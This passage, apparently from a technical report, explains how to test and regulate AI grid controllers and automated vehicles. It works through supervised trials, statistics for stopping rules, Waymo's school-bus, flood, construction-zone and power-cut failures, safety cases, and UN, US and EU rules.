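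A disagreement between the controller and the operators also doesn't show which was right. Koster reports that operators at TenneT in the Netherlands may temporarily accept a grid state in which losing one component would load others to 100–120% of their limits. They may also leave congestion alone because they expect market prices to reduce generation. A controller that proposes switching in these cases may be more cautious than the operators or may lack information they have.

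Testers can recover some of the missing feedback by periodically copying the live state into a simulator and letting the controller run the simulated grid for several hours. In the battery example, this would reveal the falling charge on the first afternoon. The result depends on the simulator's accuracy, so this test can't replace a supervised trial.

### Advice in a real control room

GridOptions, TenneT's search-based planning tool, shows what testers can learn once people start using a system's advice. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes a first version covering nine controllable substations on part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Operators use it in the evening to plan the next day, when they can wait about an hour for an answer. Fairly simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

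Those reductions come from power-flow calculations based on forecasts, not from measurements after operators carried out the plans. Viebahn and colleagues note that the forecasts are usually flawed, and suggest checking plans against real-time data as a future improvement. The figures therefore show that the tool found plans that performed better in the calculations, but not how much it relieved the real grid.

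The deployment revealed problems that a simulator scoring only line loading would miss. The full method took too long to run and produced about 20 to 30 plans a day. Operators have to understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it, so a new set every day could overload them. TenneT instead gave them a fixed list and planned to update it less often, for example monthly, after reviewing new plans with them. The display also had to mark switches that nobody could operate remotely. Koster adds that even routine switching requires coordination with people on site, because maintenance staff may be working nearby.

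An advice trial should record which plans operators reject and why, how long they take to decide, and how the measured loading compares with the forecast. If operators accept only the easy plans, good results provide little evidence of how the other plans would perform.

### How supervision hides failures and adds new ones

In the next stage, the controller acts under human supervision. Suppose it proposes 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, and a dispatcher has a short time to block each action. If the dispatcher blocks 19 of the dangerous ones, the incident record will list one failure, but without supervision there would have been 20.

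Now suppose an update halves the number of dangerous actions to ten. The dispatcher sees fewer mistakes, starts to trust the controller, and catches only 70% of the dangerous actions. Three get through instead of one, so the grid is less safe after the update. Stewart and colleagues warn that over-reliance on AI can reduce manual checks and leave failures unnoticed until they become critical.

Supervisors can also cause failures. For example, a controller might need two switching steps to relieve a transformer, with a brief rise in loading between them. A dispatcher who sees the rise and stops the sequence halfway leaves the transformer overloaded.

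Testers should count every dangerous action the controller proposes, including those that supervisors block. To measure how many dangerous proposals supervisors miss, testers can insert some without warning in a control-room simulator, where accepting one does no harm. A planned project at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory could provide a suitable setting. The laboratory's *PNNL and Amazon Partner to Advance AI Tools* (2026) announces tests of AI tools for operators in its control-centre facility, but there are no results yet.

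### Safety drivers and intervention counts

In a road trial, a trained safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when necessary. The driver catches some mistakes before they cause harm, but may wait to see whether the software will brake, which an attentive person driving the car would have no reason to do. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 14 metres during a one-second wait.

Developers and regulators have often counted interventions, also called disengagements, to measure progress. The count depends heavily on the route and the drivers' instructions. Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 kilometres. One drives in a crowded city centre, tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and records 200 interventions. The other uses quieter roads, tells its drivers to wait until danger is obvious, and records 20. The lower count doesn't show that the second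 company has better software, and a company can reduce its count just by telling drivers to wait longer.

A better measure is how many interventions prevented a crash. Testers can estimate this by continuing each drive in simulation from the moment of takeover, with the software still in control. If four of the first company's 200 interventions prevented a crash, compared with eight of the second company's 20, the ranking reverses. The estimate depends on simulated road users reacting as real people would.

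Counting interventions misses mistakes that the safety driver didn't notice. If the car passes within 40 centimetres of a cyclist and the driver does nothing, the count stays the same. Testers should calculate the safety margin for the whole drive, whether or not anyone took over.

### Measuring a live trial and deciding when to stop

After its laboratory tests, Sandia ran its voltage controller at two sites in Lubbock, Texas, including a university microgrid with a data centre. Voltage there typically ran about 5% above normal. The team compared a full day with the controller on to a full day with it off. The researchers report a visible improvement in the voltage graphs but give no figure for its size.

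Comparing one day with the controller on to one day with it off is not enough to separate its effect from changes in weather and demand. If the average voltage error normally varies by about one percentage point from day to day, the measured difference between the two days will typically be off by about 1.4 points, which could hide a one-point improvement or falsely suggest one. With 16 days on and 16 off, in random order, the difference will typically be off by only about 0.35 points.

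A limited release removes the supervisor but restricts where and when the controller may run and how much it may change. For example, a grid controller might manage one group of substations, or a driverless service might start with 20 cars in daylight. Stewart and colleagues recommend that every system have a manual override and that operations return smoothly to traditional controls when the AI goes offline. The tester should confirm this before the release by switching the controller off during a busy period and measuring the recovery.

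Serious failures should be too rare for a small release to measure, so the stopping rule also needs a more frequent warning sign, such as guard interventions. Suppose earlier tests predict two interventions in 1,000 hours, and the trial will stop if there are six. If the prediction is right and interventions are independent, the chance of stopping needlessly is less than 2%. If the true rate is eight in 1,000 hours, the chance of stopping is about 81%. A lower threshold would catch more bad controllers but also stop more trials of good ones, so the developer and tester need to agree on it before they see any results.

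## What failures in service show about the tests

Some faults pass every stage of testing and appear only in regular service. Tracing each fault to the stage that should have exposed it shows where the tests were weak. Waymo's faults of 2025 and 2026 are the best documented, because a company that recalls vehicles in the United States must describe the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

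Four failures of Waymo's cars stand out: passing stopped school buses, driving into floodwater, entering closed freeway lanes, and blocking streets during a power cut. These cases don't show how Waymo compares with human drivers, whose injury-crash rate on the same streets is more than five times Waymo's by the company's own figures.

A fault can escape the tests in several ways. The tests may leave out the scenario, or include it but apply a requirement that the dangerous behaviour meets. The simulator may be unrealistic. The controller may favour the wrong goal when two conflict, which only a test that creates the conflict will reveal. Or the developer may change the software without retesting it enough.

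Waymo describes what its software did wrong but not which tests the software had passed, so tracing the failures back to the tests is mostly inference. In the table, entries marked "stated" come from Waymo's descriptions, and the rest are inferred.

| Case | Missing scenario | Wrong requirement | Poor trade-off | Weak retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | A wrong answer from remote staff | Doing better than human drivers, instead of always waiting | Getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped (stated) | Too little replay of old bus stops after an update |
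| Flooded roads | None apparent | Slowing down counts as enough | Avoiding a sudden stop on a fast road | Too little checking of temporary limits against past storms |
| Construction zones | Closed freeway ramps | None apparent | Avoiding other hazards over staying out (stated) | A first repair that covered too few kinds of closure |
| Power cut | Hundreds of cars asking for help at once | Judging each car alone | Caution at junctions over clear streets (stated) | No full-scale repeat as the fleet grew |

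Unrealistic simulation has no column because Waymo's accounts of these cases don't describe any simulated runs.

### Stopped school buses

A driver has to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces its cars' failure to do so to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a priority vehicle, such as a bus. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

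A test of the prediction software alone could have missed this fault, because it came from how the new predictions affected an older feature. Replaying recorded bus stops through the old and new versions should have exposed it, since one version would stay stopped and the other would drive on. Waymo probably had plenty of recordings, as its cars were covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation. A test that checked only whether the car stopped would have missed the failure in the Atlanta incident behind that investigation, where the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off.

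Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. That is a low standard, because the law forbids passing a stopped school bus outright and many human drivers still do it. In Austin, Texas, cameras on the buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

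The Austin school district counted five more violations by Waymo cars soon after 5 November. These are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars may still have been running the old software. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes a more informative incident on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

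The November fix changed how the car weighed two goals, so it couldn't have prevented this. Testers needed to treat remote staff as part of the control loop and give the car wrong and late answers from them, just as they would give it faulty sensor readings.

FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district's count starts in the first week of classes in August 2025, about a month before most cars had the faulty release. Any violations in those first weeks probably had another cause.

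In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests with two cars. Two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes a statement in which Waymo called its work with the district "collaborative data collection" on light patterns and conditions, so Waymo may not have meant the session as a retest. As a retest, it would have been small. If each car had met a bus every two minutes, there would have been 240 encounters, and by the 3/n rule even a perfect record would show only that the failure rate was below about 1.3%. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that could lead a car's software to classify the car as in the way.

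In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to review whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

The fix may have lowered the weekly rate of incidents even though most of them came after it, and NHTSA's query does not conclude that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the regulator's filing, reports that NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, although the weekly rate would have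 fallen from 2.2 to 0.8. The fix would have helped, but the cars would still be breaking a requirement to wait for every bus.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022.

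Since the software detected the real water, unrealistic images in a simulator can't explain this event. The most likely gap is in the test's requirement. If a test counts any drop in speed as a correct response to a hazard, this car passes. A better margin is the distance from where the car stops to the edge of the water, which is negative if the car drives in. The tests also need to include shallow puddles, so that a controller can't pass by stopping for every wet patch.

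Waymo says the defect occurs on higher-speed roads but doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the software was weighing the flood against the risk of being hit from behind. A car travelling at 40 mph needs about 53 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and about 23 metres if it brakes hard, at 7. A tester could vary how far away the water becomes visible and how closely another car is following, to find when the controller no longer brakes for the water.

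Waymo first shrank the operating domain on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding on fast roads. It was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

A restriction like this needs its own test. Testers can apply the new limits to the forecasts available before past storms and count the flooded roads that cars would still have reached. About a month after the San Antonio incident, online videos showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company suspended service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The limits hadn't kept those two cars out of the water, though the cars may have been on slower roads that the recall didn't cover.

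### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's construction-zone recall of 3,871 vehicles covers two failures, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

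The Phoenix failures probably happened because the tests lacked a scenario. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* notes that Waymo had expanded its freeway service only the year before. A vehicle can pass tests of roadworks on city streets and tests of ordinary freeway traffic without being tested on freeway roadworks. Testing every pair of road type and hazard would close that gap, but testing under Li and colleagues' nominal conditions would not.

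The Bay Area failures show the need for a test that makes two goals conflict. For example, a slow lorry could block the open lane while cones close the lane beside it. The closed lane is empty, so a planner that measures danger mainly by the distance to other vehicles will choose it. Testing the lorry and the cones separately would not show this.

The first repair may also have been too narrow. After Phoenix, a tester could have varied the closure by replacing signs with cones, moving it from a ramp to the main road, and removing it from the car's map. One of those variants might have revealed the second failure a month before it happened.

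Waymo's June update improves recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may already be in one. Slowing down limits the harm if the first two changes fail, and it addresses the complaint of a passenger who told CBS News that his car had sped up among construction signs. A retest should therefore include runs that start with the car already past the cones.

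### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer. Waymo told California's regulator that its cars wait until they get an answer.

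During San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data reported in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo had just over 800 cars in the affected area, so some stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

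A test with one car at one dark signal would probably have passed, and Waymo states that its procedure had worked in smaller outages. The missing scenario was a large fleet requesting help from a limited remote team at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute, each answer takes half a minute, and each car drives for five minutes before it needs help again. A fleet of 150 cars makes about 27 requests a minute and gets prompt answers. With 800 cars, each car can get an answer only once every 20 minutes, so it spends 15 of those minutes waiting. A simulator that answers every request immediately would not show this delay at any fleet size.

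The requirement was probably also too narrow. Waiting for confirmation makes sense for one car, but a claim about the fleet would also have to limit how many cars may block a street and for how long. Waymo introduced the procedure as a precaution early in its deployment and began adapting it to the size of its fleet only after the outage. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, has asked for emergency exercises on paper and, where requested, on the road, with requirements that grow with the fleet.

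Waymo's fix gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Testers should check that this doesn't make the cars pull out in front of drivers who ignore a dark signal. They should also check what happens if the power cut disrupts the mobile network and the information never arrives.

### How one fault reaches the whole fleet

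In all three recalls, Waymo estimates that 100% of the listed vehicles have the defect. Mechanical faults often affect only some cars, such as those with parts from a bad batch, but a software fault is present in every car running the faulty version, and any car that encounters the conditions that trigger it can fail.

These failures therefore come in clusters. The 13 construction-zone events happened over 38 days, seven of them on one day. If they had been independent and equally likely on every day, the chance of seven falling on the same day would be about one in two million. A shared trigger, such as the same lane closure, is a far better explanation. Waymo's cars depend on the same maps and remote staff as well as the same software, which adds to the problem.

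Developers can limit the damage by updating a small part of the fleet first, but a small group also meets rare situations less often. Suppose a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week and a new version wrongly passes one in 1,000. If 5% of the cars get the update, they meet about 250 buses a week. After two weeks, there is still a 61% chance that none has made the mistake. A trial during the school holidays would not test how the cars respond to school buses. The first stage has to last until the cars have met each important situation enough times.

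Central control also lets a developer respond quickly. Waymo restricted all 3,791 vehicles on the day of the San Antonio flood. A developer can go back to the previous version if that version lacks the fault. Waymo says the school-bus behaviour appeared only with the August release, so going back might have stopped it sooner than a new fix, unless the older software had other problems.

### How to test a fix

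The first step in testing the fix is to reproduce the fault with the old software. If the old version doesn't drive past the bus in the simulator, the simulator is missing something that mattered on the road, and the new version passing the test is no evidence that the fix works.

The tester then varies the event. For the school bus, the tester changes the direction of approach, the number of lanes, the light pattern and the surrounding traffic, and has remote staff answer correctly, wrongly or late. The tester should hide some of these runs from the developers until the fix is finished.

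A fix can also cause new faults. A car that has learned never to move near a school bus may block an ambulance, or wait forever behind a broken-down bus whose stop arm is stuck. The tester should include these cases and rerun scenarios that the old version passed.

Finally, the developer should state before the release what result in service would show that the fix has failed. In the example above, the old version illegally passes about five buses a week. Suppose the fix is meant to reduce this to one in 10,000 encounters, or one every two weeks. The developer could count four or more violations in the first two weeks as a failure. A fix that only just meets its target would fail this check about 2% of the time, one that halves the old rate would fail about 73% of the time, and one that does nothing would fail 99% of the time. Passing the check doesn't show that the fix has met its target,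 which would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or six weeks.

The count has to start when each car receives the update, and somebody other than the developer should be able to check it. Austin's bus drivers hadn't reported the violations, and the district found them by reviewing camera footage. The number of encounters matters just as much, because nobody can calculate a failure rate without it. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked how many times each Waymo vehicle had met a stopped school bus, and what tests and criteria Waymo had used.

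Until the fix has passed its tests, the developer can keep the controller out of the situation where it failed. Waymo did this with floods and freeways but not with school buses. The Austin school district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon on school days. Waymo refused, and the January incident happened at 7:55 in the morning. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman criticises the company for continuing to put children in avoidable danger after at least two failed attempts at a fix. Waymo answers that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. That is relevant to whether the service as a whole should run, but it doesn't show that the fix works around school buses. The district's request would have stopped the cars for only about eight hours of each school day in one city.

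### The missing record for grids

AI grid controllers appear to have no comparable public record. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving commercial physical robots, lists the school-bus query but does not cover control-room software. NERC and ENTSO-E publish detailed investigations of what equipment and operators did during grid disturbances, but these do not amount to a list of faults in AI controllers, traced to software versions and fixes.

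Part of the reason is that grid AI mostly gives advice, and when a dispatcher rejects a dangerous plan, there is no disturbance to investigate. A useful record would therefore include rejected proposals, along with the software version, the readings the controller received and what the dispatcher did instead.

Grid testers can adapt the vehicle faults for their own tests. An update to a demand forecast could trigger an old switching rule at the wrong time, as the new predictions did beside school buses. A controller could detect an overload and reduce it without bringing the line below its limit. A planned outage could be missing from the controller's grid model, like the closed ramps in Phoenix. After a storm, controllers in a dozen regions could all send approval requests to the same few dispatchers at once.

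## Judging whether the evidence is adequate

By the time a controller is ready for release, its developer may have evidence from matched runs, thousands of simulated days, stress tests, attacks, proofs and the log of a live trial. Each supports a limited conclusion, and someone has to decide whether together they justify letting the controller act. A safety case sets out the reasons in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. New UN rules for vehicles require a safety case, but the rules for grid controllers are much looser, so grid operators mostly decide for themselves how much evidence is enough.

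### Claim, argument and evidence

HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle-engineering company, says that a safety case report should contain evidence about the vehicle and how it will operate, the safety analysis, the tests, and the organisation's safety management. The report should also contain an argument that this evidence is complete enough to support the claim.

For example, 3,000 simulated days without a failure support a claim about real days only if there is also evidence that the simulated days are representative and independent, and that the simulator is accurate enough.

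Suppose an operator wants to let a controller switch lines and split substations without human approval on a regional grid with 36 substations. The controller has to meet the same requirement and failure threshold as in the grid claim set out earlier, including that any overload must be gone by the next five-minute reading. With invented figures, the developer's case might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Argument |
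|---|---|---|
| The developer knows the main hazards | A system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) listing 40 unsafe actions | It covers every type of action the controller can take, and each unsafe action has a test |
| The simulator predicts line loading to within 2 percentage points | 59 planned switching operations on the real grid, repeated in simulation | The largest error was 1.8 points, so at least 95% of similar cases should be within 2 |
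| The controller fails on fewer than 1 day in 1,000 | 3,000 simulated days without a failure, each with a margin of at least 2 points | The 3/n rule gives this limit with 95% confidence, and the margins exceed the simulator's error |
| The tests have not overlooked a common kind of failure | 20,000 stress-test runs without a failure, using two search methods | The same searches found nine of ten planted faults |
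| The guard blocks dangerous switching | The guard blocked all 3,000 dangerous proposals in simulation | By the 3/n rule, it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 |

The arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who checks only that will accept the case.

### Attacking the case

A better way to review it is to complete the sentence "This follows only if..." for each row, then look for a test of that condition. The second row follows only if the 59 operations are a random sample of the conditions in the claim. But operators tend to schedule planned switching for quiet hours. If no line was above 60% of its limit during the 59 operations, the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the simulator is at 95%, where a congestion controller mostly operates.

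If this untested assumption is wrong, the main result may not hold. Suppose the simulator's error on heavily loaded lines is 4 points, and that the controller passed by between 2 and 4 points on 24 of the 3,000 days. Those days would no longer count as passes. If the controller would have failed on all 24 in real operation, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 1 day in 1,000 to about 11.

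The reviewer should then list what the results have in common. The failure rate, the stress tests and the guard's record all come from one simulator, so they are not three independent reasons for confidence. If each test has a 20% chance of missing a particular fault and the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If half of that 20% comes from a simulator error that hides the fault from all three, the chance is just over 10%. As a quick check, the reviewer can cross out everything that depends on the simulator, which in this case leaves only the list of hazards.

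Dates can also reveal that the developer changed a requirement after seeing the results. Suppose the original test plan allowed no overloads, and the developer later relaxed this to "gone by the next reading". Lines were briefly overloaded on 41 of the 3,000 days, so under the original plan the controller failed nearly 14 times as often as the claim allows. The new requirement may be better, since lines can tolerate a short overload. But a controller whose failure rate is at the permitted limit has a 5% chance of passing a single requirement set in advance, and up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five if the developer can choose among them after the tests. The change therefore needs its own engineering justification and 3,000 new days of testing.

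Finally, the reviewer should compare the report with the simulator's logs. Suppose the logs show ten sets of 3,000 days, but the report describes only the last. If the controller never changed and its true failure rate is 1 day in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten sets would have no failures. The developer may have a good explanation, such as having repaired the controller after each earlier set. The case should then include the failures, the repairs and the retests. The reviewer should also ask for the stress-test failures that the developer dismissed as unrealistic, because some of them may be possible in practice.

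### What the UN rules require of vehicles

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems (ADS), according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The forum approved two texts because countries belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, and each country decides how to bring it into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals.

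Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

UN News and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarise the main duties as follows.

| Duty | What the manufacturer must do |
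|---|---|
| Safety management | Run an audited system that covers development, production and service |
| Credible tests | Show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are reliable enough for the conclusions it draws |
| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk |
| Monitoring in service | Track performance and report serious incidents |
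| Data storage | Equip vehicles to record safety-relevant data |

*ADS* (2026), from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes an amendment to GTR 26, proposed two weeks before the vote, that would make manufacturers document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations. In the grid example, a rule like this would have made the developer state that nobody had checked the simulator above 60% loading. EU type-approval rules on EUR-Lex also provide for criteria to assess simulation results.

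The ADS must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", but the rules largely leave it to the manufacturer to show what that means. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements. In the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

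Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs of Regulation 185 that require manufacturers to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to decide that coverage of the operating domain was reasonable. Assessors then consider simulation, track and road tests together. Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in making this duty sound demanding. According to Foretellix, the manufacturer chooses the target, so the assessor has to examine how the scenarios were defined as well as the coverage percentage.

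Some parts of the rules are unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 that found some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them, and some instructions match no requirement. Another British paper suggests new requirements for what an ADS does when expected remote support doesn't arrive, the problem that left Waymo's cars blocking streets in San Francisco. Japan has proposed a review of how the rules should treat systems that use one AI model for the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce.

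Countries are also preparing a guidance document to help authorities apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) reports that the forum may adopt it in March 2027. If Regulation 185 takes effect in January as expected, authorities could be judging safety cases for about two months without the final guidance.

Monitoring in service should reveal some of what the safety case got wrong. A European Commission study listed by GlobalAutoRegs used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test measures that might reveal danger before a crash happens. One measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving about 88% of the time. This shows that the measure recognises dangerous driving, but not that a fleet with better scores will have fewer crashes, especially if its crashes have unusual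 causes.

Two voluntary standards give developers more detailed guidance. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers safety cases for autonomous products. Koopman, who criticised Waymo over the school buses, led the drafting. The standard lists topics that a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for driving. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers AI in road vehicles, including how developers choose training data, evaluate a model and argue that it is safe. Following either standard makes a safety case easier to review, but a developer can address every topic and still have weak evidence.

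### Self-certification in the United States

In Europe, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a problem. Sidley notes that there is no federal regulation yet for automated driving, though states can have their own permit rules.

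NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab in September 2026, a day after Tesla began offering rides in Austin, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). The agency wanted to know whether the cars comply with federal rules, because they lack the steering wheels, mirrors and brake pedals that vehicles normally need. Since that question is about equipment, a finding that the cars comply would not show that their driving software had passed any particular robustness test. NHTSA has also studied how 81 existing safety standards apply to unconventional designs, according to its *Notice and Request for Comment*.

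GTR 26 does not change this automatically. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of a GTR, and to notify the UN forum in writing if it decides it can't. Sidley predicts that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, testing and remote assistance. The public comment period is due to close in July 2027.

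China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721, applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The same software could therefore need an authority's approval in one country and only the manufacturer's own certification in another.

### Who checks an AI grid controller

No general rule in the EU or the United States appears to require a regulator or other outside body to approve an AI grid controller before an operator uses it. Operators have their own procedures for accepting new software, and regulators can step in, but neither amounts to the approval that European authorities give vehicles.

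The EU's AI Act comes closest to a dedicated rule. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Developers must make them as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect them against attacks such as adversarial inputs. The article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness, but specifies no failure rate, perturbation budget or confidence level.

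These duties will apply to critical infrastructure from December 2027. Developers in this category carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Article 15 can therefore require them to produce evidence, but nobody independent has to agree that it is adequate before release.

It can also be unclear whether a grid controller is a "safety component". In the Act as adopted in 2024, the term includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to cover a controller that could cause a blackout. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as protecting the system without being necessary for it to function. A developer could argue that a congestion controller is not a safety component because it does ordinary operating work, or that a tool like GridOptions is not one because it only prepares a decision for a human. The critical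 infrastructure category also includes road-traffic management, so it may cover an adaptive traffic signal, but cars fall mostly under vehicle-approval law.

European standards are meant to make Article 15's requirements testable for developers. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline, and the EU postponed the duties partly because the standards weren't finished. Following a standard gives a developer a legal presumption of compliance only after the EU has listed that standard in its Official Journal, so testers should check for the listing before relying on a draft. ISO/IEC 24029-2 can help with the mathematics of robustness, but it doesn't supply the missing threshold.

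In North America, NERC's mandatory standards mostly regulate the companies that run the grid, whatever software they use. For example, control-room staff who perform reliability tasks must be certified. This rule suits AI that gives advice, because a qualified person remains responsible, but it provides no way to judge a controller that acts faster than that person can. NERC's cybersecurity standards require tests before some changes to the most critical control systems. Those tests check that security protections still work, so a controller could pass them and still choose dangerous switching actions. Laboratory programmes such as TAIGR may eventually offer suitable tests, but they are voluntary.

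In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to list all their uses of AI and disclose their policies, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's concerns include cyberattacks, wrong settings and "functional brittleness". Its definition of AI covers systems that make recommendations as well as decisions, so the list should include advisory tools. The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with common frameworks for managing AI. That comparison could reveal that a utility has no testing process, but an inventory can't show whether a particular controller is robust.

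### Fixed pass marks or safety cases

The UN rules reopened a dispute about how much regulators should rely on safety cases. A fixed pass mark holds every controller to the same requirement and lets outsiders compare the results. US law favours this approach because federal vehicle standards must be objective. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported adopting the GTR but complained that it gives no clear benchmark for sufficient testing. It also argued that rules about a company's internal processes don't set a minimum level of safety, and that outside reviewers don't make those processes less subjective.

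Consumer Reports (2026) agrees that comparing an ADS with a competent and careful driver is insufficient without objective criteria, but it disagrees about outside review. It warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a documentation exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. The carmakers' group replies, in effect, that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess an ADS in the full range of situations.

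A safety case can cover a new sensor, an unusual road or a hazard that no regulator thought of, but two assessors may reach different conclusions from the same evidence. An assessor who depends on the developer for future work also has a reason to be lenient. One way to check assessors is to plant ten flaws in a practice case, such as a missing set of tests or a shared simulator, and count how many they find. An assessor who finds only four should not review a real case alone.

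Fixed tests have the opposite weakness, because developers can train for them. If a regulator publishes 50 cut-in scenarios, a developer can adjust its software until it passes them all, but the software may still fail one in ten of the cut-ins that the regulator didn't publish. The regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the ranges, the threshold and the sampling method, but drawing new scenarios for each test. Results then remain comparable, and the developer can't tune its software to the exact scenarios in the test.

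Training for the test is less of a problem when the test includes every case that matters. A grid with 186 lines has only 186 single-line losses, whereas vehicles have no equivalent short list of cases. A grid operator would be glad if a developer made the controller handle all 186, but passing at one level of demand doesn't show that the controller would pass at another.

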